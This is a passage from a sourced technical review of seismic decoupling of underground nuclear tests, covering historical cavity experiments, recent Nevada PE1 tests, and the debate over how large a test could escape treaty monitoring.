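The evidence on decoupling comes from a handful of nuclear explosions and several series of small chemical ones. The National Research Council lists three known decoupled nuclear tests, the latest from 1985. Most controlled comparisons used chemical charges of a few tons or less.

### Cowboy

American researchers began testing Latter's theory in the year he proposed it. The Cowboy series ran from December 1959 to March 1960 in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* describes how the researchers fired charges in pairs, one in a spherical cavity with a radius of 1.8 m or 4.6 m and the other packed tightly in the salt. Charges ranged from 9 kg to a few tons. Instruments on the surface recorded ground motion up to 100 km away, at frequencies from 0.5 to 100 Hz. Because both explosions in a pair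 were in the same salt, the researchers could attribute most of the difference between them to the cavity.

The explosions in cavities produced much weaker waves. Latter concluded that the principle was correct and kept 300 as the best estimate of the decoupling factor for a cavity in salt compared with a coupled explosion in Nevada tuff. Murphy and colleagues, citing a later analysis, put the factor for the fully decoupled Cowboy shots at about 70, close to the result of the nuclear test that followed.

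Because the decoupling factor seemed to fall only gradually in an overloaded cavity, Latter also thought a tester could fire 20 kt in a cavity no larger than some that already existed and escape detection by the monitoring network then under discussion in Geneva. He was extrapolating a long way from charges of a few tons, and the 1976 Soviet test at Azgir gave strong evidence against his conclusion.

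### The Soviet series in Kirghizia

In the summer of 1960, Soviet researchers ran a similar series in a uranium mine in Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They began publishing details only in the 1990s, when Murphy and colleagues analysed the data jointly with Russian scientists. The explosions took place in hard limestone, 290 m below the surface. The researchers used three spherical chambers, with radii of 1.81, 2.88 and 4.92 m, and two elongated ones. They set off 12 charges in the chambers and 10 packed tightly in the rock, with yields of 0.1, 1 and 6 tons. Sensors in the mine recorded the motion 10 to 250 m away.

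The results supported the theory that once a cavity is large enough, enlarging it does not reduce ground motion further. A 0.1-ton charge moved the ground by about the same amount in all three spheres, although the largest had 20 times the volume of the smallest. The largest sphere also decoupled a bigger explosion than expected. Murphy and colleagues scaled from the Sterling test and calculated that fully decoupling a 6-ton nuclear explosion at this depth would take a cavity 5.8 m in radius, with about 60 percent more volume than the largest sphere. Yet the 6-ton charge in that sphere moved the ground only in proportion to its yield, as a fully decoupled explosion should.

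The measured decoupling factor was lower than an evader would want. For a 1-ton charge in the middle-sized sphere, the peak ground displacement was about a tenth of that from a coupled charge. Peak displacements are a poor basis for the factor, however, because the two explosions produced their strongest motion at different frequencies. Comparing the signals frequency by frequency gave a maximum factor of about 25, near 75 Hz. An earlier estimate of 50 came from a calibration error. The corrected figure still depends on a single usable recording of the decoupled explosion.

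The decoupling factor also depended on the position of the charge. It dropped to about 10 when the researchers placed a 1-ton charge 1 m from the wall of the largest sphere. The explosion probably hit the nearby wall much harder and deformed it permanently, which reduced the benefit of the large cavity.

To test the effect of shape, the researchers fired 0.1-ton charges in the two elongated chambers, one about 6 m long and 2 m across, the other 12 m long, 2 m wide and 1 m high. Both had about the same volume as the smallest sphere, and charges at their centres moved the ground about as much as the charge in the sphere. A charge near one end of the longer chamber produced somewhat stronger motion, but only at sensors within about 10 m. Kitov later gave a decoupling factor of 5 to 10 for elongated, tunnel-like cavities. This range is closer to the ratio of peak displacements than to the factor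 of 25 from the frequency analysis, which may explain why it is so low.

Other chemical tests in limestone gave scattered results. Researchers fired charges of 0.1 to 4 tons in rectangular chambers, 2 by 4 by 8.5 m, near Magdalena, New Mexico. Murphy and colleagues report decoupling factors of about 10 to 70 for the tests most comparable to the 1-ton explosion in Kirghizia. The New Mexico chambers were open to the mine, so gas could escape, which makes the low-frequency results less certain.

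Chemical explosions in hard rock usually have decoupling factors of 20 to 40, well below the factor of about 70 in salt. If nuclear explosions in hard rock had the same factors, a fully decoupled 1 kt test in a region that transmits waves efficiently would have a magnitude of about 2.9 to 3.2, rather than 2.6 in salt, making it noticeably easier to detect. But simulations suggest that chemical explosions in salt decouple less well than nuclear ones of the same yield, so the true factor for a nuclear test in hard rock could be higher. No known nuclear test has measured that factor under full decoupling.

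### Salmon and Sterling

The only nuclear demonstration of nearly complete decoupling took place in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964, American researchers set off Salmon, a coupled explosion of 5.3 kt, which left a cavity about 17 m in radius at a depth of 828 m. They fired the 0.38 kt Sterling explosion inside that cavity in December 1966. Salmon provided a coupled reference at the same spot, but the researchers had to scale its signal down to Sterling's yield before comparing the two.

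The decoupling factor was 72, plus or minus 8. At low frequencies, the 380-tonne Sterling explosion therefore produced waves like those of a coupled explosion of about 5 tonnes.

Sterling exceeded the limit Latter had set for pressure on the cavity wall. With γ at 1.2, the gas-pressure formula gives about 16 million pascals in a cavity of this size, compared with an overburden pressure of about 18 million. The National Research Council likewise puts the gas pressure at 0.9 times the overburden pressure, or 1.8 times Latter's limit. Even so, Denny and Goodman judged the explosion nearly fully decoupled.

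Some permanent or otherwise inelastic deformation extended about 80 m from the explosion, nearly five times the radius of the cavity. In the simple model, the corner frequency should reflect this larger region, but it matched the size of the cavity instead. The National Research Council therefore recommends relying more on measured factors and cavity sizes than on the "vague concept" of an elastic radius.

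In debates about test bans, some people soon used Sterling's factor of 70 to claim that a 70 kt explosion could pass for 1 kt and so escape detection. The National Research Council rejects this claim because nobody could fully decouple 70 kt, and because the International Monitoring System would confidently detect a coupled 1 kt explosion anyway. Sterling demonstrated the factor at 0.38 kt, and applying it to several kilotons requires further assumptions about the rock and the cavity.

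### Azgir

The Soviet Union tried decoupling at a much larger yield. In 1971, it set off a coupled 64 kt explosion in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and left a cavity nearly 1 km underground with an average diameter of 74 m. In 1976, Soviet researchers fired a device of 8 to 10 kt in this cavity.

Stations across Europe and Asia, and as far away as Canada, clearly recorded the second explosion, which had a magnitude of 4.06. The National Research Council calculates a decoupling factor of only 12 to 15 from measurements at stations 785 to 2,760 km away.

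This factor comes from the magnitudes of the two explosions, which differ by 2.00 units, so the first explosion's waves had 100 times the amplitude of the second's. The first explosion also had 6.4 to 8 times the yield. If amplitude grows in proportion to yield at a constant depth, dividing 100 by that ratio leaves a factor of 12.5 to 15.6 for the cavity. With the shallower slope of 0.75 from the standard formula, the factor would be 21 to 25, still far below Sterling's.

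The device was too powerful for the cavity to decouple it fully. Experts generally agree that fully decoupling 5 kt would require a salt cavity almost exactly this size at a depth of about 900 m. The following comparison uses the same gas-pressure formula for both tests.

| | Sterling, 1966 | Azgir, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.38 kt | 8 to 10 kt |
| Cavity radius | 17 m | 37 m |
| Gas pressure divided by overburden pressure | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
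| Calculated decoupling factor | about 125 | 50 to 65 |
| Measured decoupling factor | 72 | 12 to 15 |

Roughly doubling the relative pressure cut the decoupling factor about fivefold. This is the main evidence for the National Research Council's view that decoupling in salt deteriorates sharply once the gas pressure exceeds the overburden pressure. Two tests are too few to establish the exact shape of the decline, but they fit poorly with Latter's expectation that it would be gradual.

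Overloading a cavity can therefore strengthen the seismic signal by much more than it raises the yield. The National Research Council used the Azgir data and a decoupling factor of 70 to estimate that fully decoupled explosions at that site would have magnitudes of 2.4 at 1 kt and 3.4 at 10 kt. On the same scale, a 5 kt explosion in the 1976 cavity would have had a magnitude of about 3.1. The Soviet researchers instead fired 8 to 10 kt, which at most doubled the yield but made the seismic waves about nine times stronger.

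### Whether the Azgir test was hidden

Kitov gives a different account of Azgir. In his study of seismic events near Lop Nur, he writes that the cavity hid an explosion called Azgir-3-2 from seismic observation outside the Soviet Union. The National Research Council does not use this name, but Murphy and Barker label the coupled explosion "III" and the later one in its cavity "III-2". They put III-2 at a depth of 987 m and date the 8 kt decoupling test at Azgir to 29 March 1976. The depth, year and yield match the explosion the council describes, so Kitov almost certainly means the same test.

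Kitov gives no recordings or magnitude to support his claim. The National Research Council gives a magnitude and measurements from distant stations, so its account is much more convincing. According to the council, news reports promptly identified the event as a decoupled nuclear test.

The Soviet Union also set off several nuclear explosions in a water-filled cavity at Azgir between 1975 and 1979, including one of only 0.01 kt. Foreign stations could well have missed an explosion that small, but it took place in the second Azgir cavity, and Kitov names the third cavity.

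The cavity did disguise the yield, so a weaker version of his claim would be correct. By the standard formulas, a coupled explosion of magnitude 4.06 would yield only about 300 to 400 tonnes, so an observer who assumed good coupling would have underestimated the yield by a factor of roughly 20 to 30.

Kitov also argues that a tester could hide an explosion of about 1 kt in a cavity with a radius of about 20 m. The Azgir explosion cannot support this conclusion, since it was far larger and foreign stations detected it. The Sterling explosion is better evidence, but only for how much a cavity muffles the signal. Whether the remaining signal would escape detection depends on the stations nearby.

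### Overloaded cavities in other rocks

The United States conducted several nuclear tests in cavities in Nevada, but researchers learned little about full decoupling from them. The 1985 Mill Yard test took place in soft rock, in a hemispherical chamber with a radius of 11 m. Researchers disagree about how much the chamber weakened the seismic waves. The National Research Council estimates that fully decoupling 1 kt in the same rock would require a cavity with a radius of about 40 m, which has 96 times the volume of the Mill Yard chamber. Two somewhat larger explosions in chambers the same size as Mill Yard's may also have been slightly decoupled. Mill Yard would also have been harder to keep secret because 5.9 curies of radioactive material escaped into the atmosphere when workers purged the tunnel.

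The Misty Echo test, in another 11 m hemisphere, gave clearer evidence about overloaded cavities. Its yield was large enough to damage the surrounding rock. Garbin's *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events* compared it with Mineral Quarry, a coupled test nearby. Surface recordings were inconclusive because the waves had passed through different rock on the way up. Garbin therefore used underground accelerometers within 400 m of each explosion and scaled the Mineral Quarry signal to Misty Echo's yield.

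Garbin found no decoupling in Misty Echo. Its waves were about twice as strong as those of an equivalent coupled explosion. This agrees with calculations by Terhune and colleagues, in which a cavity about 2 m in radius strengthened the waves from a 1 kt explosion in granite the most. Garbin puts the radius of Misty Echo's cavity at slightly more than 2 m when scaled to 1 kt, although the rock was different.

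Swedish tests in granite gave a much more encouraging result for a tester. Lindholm, Ringdal, Kvaerna and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis and Simulation of Chemical Explosions in Nonspherical Cavities in Granite*, studied 15 chemical explosions at Älvdalen between 1986 and 2002. The charges weighed 500 kg to 10 tonnes, and the three roughly rectangular chambers had volumes of 200, 300 and 1,000 cubic metres. Regional seismic stations recorded the explosions. Only the smallest charges in the largest chamber were fully decoupled, and others exceeded the limit for full decoupling by a factor of up to 25.

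In the Älvdalen granite, the decoupling factor stayed fairly constant until the overload reached about 10 times Latter's limit, then fell rapidly. In salt, it had already collapsed at three to four times the limit. The shallow depth at Älvdalen may account for some of this difference. At 100 m, the overlying rock weighs little, so Latter's criterion allows only a low pressure, but strong granite may withstand considerably more. It would be risky to assume the same tolerance for a kiloton explosion 1 km down, where the pressures would be far higher.

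### What happens when a tester relies on calculation

Computer models predicted too much muffling for both large tests in salt. Shortly before Sterling, a calculation predicted a muffling factor of about 125, but researchers later measured 72. Modellers then adjusted their codes to reproduce Sterling. When they applied the adjusted codes to Azgir, they got factors of 50 to 65, roughly three to five times too high.

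The second failure is more worrying for a tester because the models had already been corrected with the best available measurement and still failed when the yield and the overload increased. Models also overestimated the decoupling factors in the Cowboy experiments. A 1993 paper on the problem by Goldstein and Glenn is subtitled "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" The National Research Council suspects that the salt around the cavities behaved differently from the samples researchers had tested. Laboratory samples are small, and an earlier nuclear explosion or the use of water to dissolve a cavity may change the surrounding salt.

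An error of this size could easily expose a test. A tester who trusted the calculated factors for Azgir would have expected a magnitude of about 3.4 to 3.5, near the estimated 90 percent detection threshold for primary stations in Asia and Europe in 2007. The actual magnitude was 4.06, well above that threshold.

Calculations can also err in the tester's favour, as the 6-ton charge in Kirghizia and the overloaded chambers in Sweden suggest. But a tester would not know the direction of the error until after the explosion. The safest response would be to use a much larger cavity or a much smaller yield than the calculations indicated. The National Research Council concludes that anyone relying on Sterling and computer codes for a test in salt would have to make very conservative assumptions or give up the method.

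Monitors face the same lack of data. Murphy and colleagues consider the experimental record too sparse and uncertain to settle several important questions, including how well cavities of different sizes and shapes would work. A monitor cannot safely treat the Azgir decoupling factor as an evader's upper limit, because a better-matched cavity would probably have reduced the seismic signal much more.

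### American experiments since 2021

The United States has started a new series, Physics Experiment 1 (PE1), to fill some of these gaps. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes seven experiments in and around P Tunnel at the Nevada National Security Site. The first three experiments, in 2021 and 2022, involved no explosion. Researchers tracked smoke and radioactive gas in the air and sent electromagnetic pulses through the rock from an underground coil.

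The first explosion, PE1-A, followed on 18 October 2023. Researchers set off 13,580 kg of a military explosive based on RDX and TNT, with dry sand filling the space around it. It yielded the equivalent of 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Seismic stations recorded it at least 300 km away, and instruments in the tunnel detected tracer gases over the following hours and days. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 1.7, according to Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US*. The explosion was coupled, so it provides a reference for later tests but does not measure decoupling.

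The plan was to repeat the explosion with the same charge in two empty hemispherical chambers. PE1-B would use a chamber with an 11 m radius, for full decoupling, and PE1-DL one with a 3.8 m radius, for partial decoupling. Myers and colleagues scheduled the tests for 2026 and 2027, and *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025) reported that preparations for both were under way. Because the charge and the general type of rock stay the same, researchers should be able to separate the effect of the chamber from most other influences.

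On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) said researchers used radioactive tracers and collected seismic, acoustic, electromagnetic, chemical and weather data. The agency linked the work to the US allegation that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that China has called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

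The NNSA announcement did not include the size of the charge or any results. The location, date and purpose match PE1-B, so this was probably the planned explosion of 13,580 kg in the 11 m chamber. If so, the chamber had the same dimensions as Mill Yard's. It could fully decouple only about 10 tonnes of nuclear yield by the National Research Council's estimate for that rock, but the planned charge was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT. The overload would be similar to that of Sterling, which was still nearly fully decoupled.

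The September explosion may not have been the first recent American experiment of this kind. *Thermochemical Modeling of a Series of Cavity-Decoupled Explosions* (McClurg, Euler and Bradley, 2023), a conference abstract that was later withdrawn, mentions large chemical explosions in another Nevada tunnel, X-Tunnel. It compares measured pressures and temperatures with a model but gives no decoupling factors.

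Measuring the decoupling factor for PE1-B would show how well current models predict it in soft volcanic rock. PE1-DL could reveal more, because the models have performed worst for overloaded cavities. Neither explosion can directly show what would happen at several kilotons in salt or granite, because the yield would be more than a hundred times larger and the rock would behave differently.

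## What else a hidden test has to get right

To hide a nuclear test in a cavity, a tester must do more than weaken its seismic waves. The tester also needs suitable rock, a stable cavity, somewhere to put the waste, a seal against radioactive gas, the silence of everyone involved and a device that performs as planned. The National Academy of Sciences (2002), in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, therefore rejects as implausible an estimate that explosions of up to 7 kt could escape notice, because it considers only seismic waves. The estimate assumes that a network detects coupled explosions down to about 100 tonnes and that a cavity weakens the waves by a factor of 70.

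Each requirement lowers the chance that a test stays hidden. If a tester had a 90 percent chance of meeting each of seven requirements, and the chances were independent, it would have a 48 percent chance of meeting them all. The 90 percent is only an illustration, since there are no data to estimate it from. The chances are probably not independent either, because a country with long testing experience would do better at several steps.

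### Salt and hard rock

The choice of rock affects most of the other problems.

| | Salt | Hard rock, such as granite |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Thick deposits in some regions | Almost everywhere |
| Usual way to make a large cavity | Dissolving the salt with water | Drilling and blasting |
| Waste | Brine | Broken rock |
| Cracks after an explosion | Tend to close | Stay open |
| Typical decoupling factor | About 70 | 20 to 40, from chemical explosions only |

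The National Research Council reports no known salt deposits in North Korea, and none thick enough at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites. Salt is widespread in Iran and in other parts of China. Most salt regions have few earthquakes, and salt miners do not use large explosive charges, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention. It would stand out less in Iran, Iraq, Syria and northern Algeria. Leith points out that these countries have salt in areas with both earthquakes and oil drilling, which could provide innocent explanations for a seismic event or for unusual activity on the ground.

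Salt flows slowly under pressure, which limits how deep a cavity can be. Air-filled cavities in salt generally become unstable somewhere between 880 and 1,280 m down. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to make 15 storage cavities in salt near Astrakhan, at depths of 900 to 1,100 m, and most, perhaps all, closed within several years. A shallow cavity, however, may fail to contain the explosion. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) describes a 1.1 kt Soviet explosion in 1966, only 165 m down in salt, that left a water-filled crater visible on satellite images.

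Dissolving salt to make a cavity takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water per cubic metre of salt. The standard 65,000-cubic-metre cavity for a 1 kt test would need about 450,000 cubic metres of water and produce at least as much brine. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a cavity for a 5 kt test would take many months, perhaps a year, of continuous pumping. This much water is scarce in the dry parts of Iran, Pakistan and north-western China. If the brine went into a river or lake, monitors could detect the extra salt.

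The tester would then have to empty the cavity, because an explosion in brine is well coupled. Storage companies avoid removing the brine without replacing it with another fluid, because the liquid helps hold up the walls. No decoupled nuclear test is known to have used a mined salt cavity. Sterling and Azgir both used cavities left by earlier nuclear explosions.

In hard rock, a cavity to decouple a 1 kt test requires removing 34,000 to 65,000 cubic metres of material, depending on which estimate of the required radius is right. That is roughly 90,000 to 170,000 tonnes, or several thousand lorry loads. The experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted in 1988 agreed that existing methods could probably produce a cavity 25 m in radius. Anything larger would require extensive reinforcement of the surrounding rock, which nobody had tried on that scale. J. E. Carothers, who once headed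 the American panel that reviewed tests for leaks, said in 1992 that a hard-rock cavity for 20 kt would be an unprecedented feat of engineering, and Sykes reports that Carothers would not have entered one.

Hard rock usually contains cracks and faults every few metres or tens of metres. A small chemical experiment may fit between them, but a cavity sized for a kiloton explosion would cut through many. Scaling up results from the small experiments is therefore risky, and the larger cavity has more places where it could collapse or leak gas.

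Collapse can be dangerous and very visible. After the American test Midas Myth in 1984, the ground above the explosion unexpectedly caved in and formed a crater, killing one man and injuring 14 others.

### Cavities that already exist

A tester could avoid digging by using a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion in salt. Such a cavity can fully decouple only a test with about a twentieth to a fourteenth of the yield of the explosion that created it. Fully decoupling a 1 kt test would therefore require a cavity from an explosion of about 14 to 20 kt, which seismic stations would have recorded clearly.

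The National Research Council counts eight Soviet cavities that could fully decouple 1 kt or more, the largest up to 4.2 kt. All eight are at Azgir in Kazakhstan or Bukhara in Uzbekistan, so Russia lost control of them when the Soviet Union broke up. The cavities in Russia could fully decouple at most 0.5 to 0.9 kt. Monitors know where all these sites are and would look closely at any seismic event near them.

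In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment listed more than 20 Soviet cavities of this size, including several near Orenburg and Lake Baikal in Russia. It had to estimate the yields of the original explosions from seismic waves, with an uncertainty of about 50 percent. The shorter list is more reliable because Soviet and Russian scientists had released data on the explosions by the time it was compiled.

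A large cavern built for another purpose may be too shallow for a nuclear test. An ice rink built inside a Norwegian mountain for the 1994 Winter Olympics spans 61 m, but only 25 to 50 m of rock covers it, far too little to contain more than a tiny nuclear explosion. Sykes examined a list, which Leith helped compile, of ten of the world's largest hard-rock cavities. Five were too shallow, and the list gave no depth for two more. The other three, built for hydroelectric power, were large and deep enough for an explosion of about 1.5 kt, but their long, narrow shapes would raise the risk of gas leaks.

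### Radioactive gas

Decoupling may make it harder to contain radioactive xenon, the gas that can reveal an explosion as nuclear. A coupled explosion melts and crushes the rock around it, and engineers learned over hundreds of tests how to seal such explosions. The National Research Council considers those methods largely irrelevant to a decoupled test, which leaves the wall unmelted. In the standard 1 kt cavity, hot, high-pressure gas would push against about 8,000 square metres of wall and could escape through any crack. An elongated cavity has more wall area for the same volume.

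The historical record shows how often gas escapes from ordinary tests. These are the figures Leith compiled:

| Test site | Rock | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | Granite and similar rocks | About half of 345 tests leaked gas |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Mostly hard rock | 28 of 42 tests leaked gas |
| French Pacific site | Basalt under coral reef | 121 of 140 tests showed no sign of failure |
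| Azgir, Kazakhstan | Salt | Containment apparently very good, but few data |

The Soviet figures may overstate the risk of a leak for a tester who wanted secrecy. Leith notes that Soviet engineers mainly tried to prevent sudden releases and accepted that gas would seep out later. V. V. Adushkin, a senior Russian scientist, thought full containment of a decoupled test in hard rock was feasible, based on Soviet experience with explosions in small underground rooms. Leith calls this speculative, because the Soviet Union never fully decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock.

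Seepage is a problem for a secret test because gas can reach the surface long after the explosion. In 1993, American researchers set off 1 kt of chemical explosives under the Nevada Test Site with two tracer gases. Sykes reports that instruments detected the tracers at the surface, along faults, for months afterwards. In *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* (2016), Carrigan, Sun and colleagues combined another tracer experiment with computer simulations. They found that containment delays the arrival of radioactive xenon at the surface but lengthens the period in which monitors can detect it. Pressure in the cavity also strongly affected the natural radon escaping from the ground, so a large local rise in radon might help inspectors find a test site.

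*Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* (2022) cites a prediction that gas seeping slowly through fractures could be detectable tens to more than a thousand kilometres away, depending on the geology, depth, yield and changes in air pressure. *Permeability scaling relationships of volcanic tuff* (2025) describes measurements of how easily gas moves through the rock at the site of the PE1 experiments in Nevada. Researchers need such measurements to predict when and where gas will emerge. A tester would face the same uncertainty with much less opportunity to experiment.

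A leak may still go unnoticed, because wind has to carry the gas to a monitoring station before too much of it decays. Xenon-133, one of the isotopes monitors look for, loses half its activity about every five days, so less than a thousandth remains after two months. Leith thought that a small, deeply buried test in hard rock might seep but was unlikely to release enough gas for the IMS to identify. The National Research Council replied in 2012 that instruments could by then detect noble gases at much lower concentrations than a decade earlier. Failing to detect xenon after a suspicious event is therefore weak evidence that no nuclear test took place, although a clear xenon signal is strong evidence of one.

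### Signs above ground and the people involved

Radar satellites can measure small movements of the ground. They record the phase of the reflected radar waves, which is the point the waves have reached in their cycle. If the ground rises or sinks between two passes, the phase changes, and computers can turn the difference into a map of the movement. The National Research Council lists such movement during construction, after construction and after the explosion as a possible sign of a test.

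*Mining-Induced Time-Series Deformation Investigation Based on SBAS-InSAR Technique* (2019) applied the method to Sentinel-1A satellite images to study ground movement at a commercial salt mine in Hunan, China, where operators dissolve the salt underground. The mine covers 5.7 square kilometres and has operated since 2002, so it should disturb the surface more than a single deep cavity would. Ordinary mines also make the ground sink, so a radar map can show where to look but not why someone dug there.

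Preparations can also give a test site away. In 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing an underground test in the Kalahari Desert, and the actions that followed stopped the work. But the National Academy of Sciences says that US intelligence had missed the preparations, so the case also shows that they can be overlooked.

The cavity remains as evidence after the test. Esterhazy, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Insights into the Modeling of Seismic Waves*, simulated how seismic waves scatter when they pass a spherical cavity about as wide as one wavelength. They compared the result with an exact solution, as a step towards a method that inspectors could use to find cavities. The calculation assumed a perfect sphere in uniform rock, so it doesn't show how well inspectors could find a cavity at a real site.

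A secret test needs miners, engineers, weapon designers and instrument operators. All of them would have to stay silent, as would the officials who received the results. The National Academy of Sciences adds that developing a usable weapon would often take a series of tests. Each test would create another chance of a leak or a seismic detection, and repeated events at the same spot would look suspicious. This obstacle is hard to weigh because the academy and the National Research Council both raise secrecy as an issue for the tester, but neither estimates the chance of exposure.

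### A yield larger than planned

A tester has to choose the size of the cavity before knowing exactly how powerful the explosion will be. The yield is hardest to predict for a new design, which is also the kind that most needs testing. If the yield is too large for the cavity, the cavity muffles the explosion much less, as happened at Azgir.

Suppose a tester in a region that transmits waves efficiently builds a cavity for exactly 1 kt under Latter's criterion. With a decoupling factor of 70, the planned explosion would have a magnitude of about 2.6. If the device instead releases 3 kt, the gas pressure rises to 1.5 times the overburden pressure, and the decoupling factor is no more than about 15, judging by the Azgir data. Tripling the yield therefore makes the waves about 14 times stronger. The magnitude rises to about 3.75, well above the 2007 detection threshold of 3.4 for most of Asia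 and Europe.

The higher pressure would also increase the risk of a gas leak or a collapse. A much larger cavity would provide a margin of safety but would add to the excavation and waste that might expose the project.

### Hiding a test among mine blasts

Mine masking means firing a nuclear device at almost the same time and place as a large mine blast, so that analysts attribute all the seismic waves to the mine. In the United States, about 30 mine blasts of more than 50 tons occur on a typical day, several each month reach about a kiloton, and some exceed 10 kilotons.

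Most mine blasts make surprisingly weak seismic waves because mining companies want to break or move rock, and shaking the ground wastes energy. They divide the explosive into many small charges, typically less than 100 kg each, and fire them one after another. The largest blasts last tens of seconds. The pulses reach a seismic station spread out over that time instead of combining, so the strongest P-wave is about as large as a single charge would produce.

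A 1998 survey by Khalturin and colleagues, which the National Research Council cites, found that firing charges in sequence usually makes the seismic signal from blasts in the former Soviet Union 30 to 100 times weaker than that from a single explosion of the same total size. At a few places the signal was only about three times weaker. A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost instantly, so it tends to stand out from the small charges fired around it.

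Few mines produce signals strong enough to cover a test. The council's seismologists searched the IMS bulletin for 2007 and 2008 for places where events occurred only in daylight, which suggests mine blasts because earthquakes are equally common at night. They found six mining regions with events of about magnitude 3.5 or more, including Wyoming, western Siberia and eastern Australia. The largest had a magnitude of 4.0.

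Smith's 1993 comparison of recordings suggested that a single explosion could stay hidden in a mine blast only if it made up no more than 10 percent of the total explosive. Based on this rule, the National Research Council puts the largest masked test at about 20 to 60 tonnes in one passage, but at a few hundred tonnes or less in its summary. The lower range is 10 percent of the yield of a coupled explosion with the same magnitude as the mine blast. The higher figure makes sense only as 10 percent of the full weight of explosive in a blast of several kilotons.

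The lower range is more convincing. By the standard formula, a coupled explosion of 300 tonnes in an efficient region has a magnitude of about 3.9, as large as nearly all of the biggest mine events. A mine event no stronger than the explosion could hardly mask it. To mask a one-kiloton explosion, a tester would also have to decouple it, and would face all the obstacles to decoupling.

Frequent blasting also helps the monitors by giving them many earlier recordings from the same mine. Cross-correlating a new event with those recordings can reveal whether it differs from the usual pattern. Surface blasts produce low-frequency sound in the air, while a deeply buried explosion produces much less, so comparing the sound with the seismic waves can suggest how much of the energy came from underground.

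Mines also produce rockbursts, which are harder to interpret. A rockburst is a sudden, violent failure of rock under stress, often in a tunnel. In Science News, Perkins quotes the seismologist John R. Murphy's warning that rockbursts can produce ground vibrations like those of large explosions. The National Research Council says analysts now have a reliable way to tell them apart, because an explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards while a rockburst or mine collapse moves it inwards. This works only if stations record the event clearly enough to show the direction of motion.

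Politics could make it hard to settle whether a suspicious event was a masked test. The treaty calls for states to report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but reporting is voluntary. If a government said the event was a large chemical blast, other states could not easily check the claim and might struggle to win support for an inspection.

### The dispute over 1 to 10 kilotons

Experts broadly agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt. The main dispute concerns yields between 1 and 10 kt.

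Larry Turnbull, then chief scientist of the US intelligence community's arms control staff, argued in 1998 that decoupling was credible for many countries. Sykes quotes Turnbull's two reasons. The mining and petroleum industries had shown that large cavities could be built in both salt and hard rock, at a modest cost compared with producing nuclear material. Published work also indicated that a tester could contain the debris and gas in either.

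Sykes replied that this argument relied too heavily on the volume of existing cavities, many of which were too shallow or depended on pillars that an explosion might destroy. Turnbull had also cited two Soviet nuclear explosions in mines as examples of evasive testing. The first, of 2.1 kt on the Kola Peninsula in 1972, had a magnitude of 4.6 and was recorded by 47 stations, so it was well coupled. The second, of 0.3 kt in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, had a magnitude of 3.3. The National Research Council attributes its weaker waves to soft rock, and a seismic array in Norway still recorded it.

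Leith took a position closer to Turnbull's. He concluded that almost any country could muffle a test below about 1 kt, and that hard-rock cavities for up to about 10 kt were feasible, though very demanding. He thought monitoring networks limited evasion more than geology or engineering did. This conclusion relied partly on computer simulations, published by J. L. Stevens and colleagues in 1991, which suggested that elongated cavities worked well and that even an overloaded cavity could muffle an explosion considerably.

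The National Research Council's seismology subcommittee objected that the Stevens calculations for overloaded cavities in salt did not fit the Azgir test or the Cowboy experiments. If the models failed in fairly uniform salt, they were likely to be less reliable in cracked granite. The subcommittee concluded that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, were not credible for countries of concern to the United States and would probably be detected.

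For hard rock, the subcommittee advised monitors to assume a decoupling factor of at most 40. It thought a cautious tester would count on only 10 to 20 and would stay below about 500 tonnes. In a region that transmits seismic waves efficiently, a 500-tonne test decoupled by a factor of 10 to 20 would have a magnitude of about 2.9 to 3.2. That is below the 2007 threshold for much of Asia, but good regional networks could detect it.

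In 1999, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America considered decoupling credible only for countries with extensive testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. They added that no country could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests.

The two sides disagree partly because they asked different questions. Turnbull and Leith mostly asked whether a determined country could carry out each step, while the subcommittee asked whether a country could be confident of completing every step without being caught. The subcommittee's question is more useful for predicting what a government that greatly fears exposure would do, but a government willing to gamble might test at much poorer odds. The subcommittee has the stronger case on the physics of overloaded cavities, because its evidence comes from a nuclear test and the other side's comes from calculations. Its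 case is weaker on secrecy and concealment, where neither side has much evidence.

The National Research Council's main committee found no new technical developments by 2012 that would make decoupling or mine masking easier. Decoupling in hard rock remains the greatest technical uncertainty. Leith acknowledged this and called for chemical experiments in hard-rock cavities, but the chambers of the current PE1 series are in volcanic tuff, a poor substitute for granite.

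## How estimates of the largest test that could be hidden have changed

The dispute over tests of 1 to 10 kt continues an argument that began in 1958. In 1960, Albert Latter thought a tester could hide 100 kt from the monitoring network then planned. By 2012, the National Academies had put the limit below 1 kt across most of the northern continents, even for a fully decoupled test. Estimates for ordinary coupled tests also fell, partly for different reasons.

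### The Geneva system

In early 1958, scientists had seismic records from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe drew on those records and concluded in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, supported by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to 1 or 2 kt.

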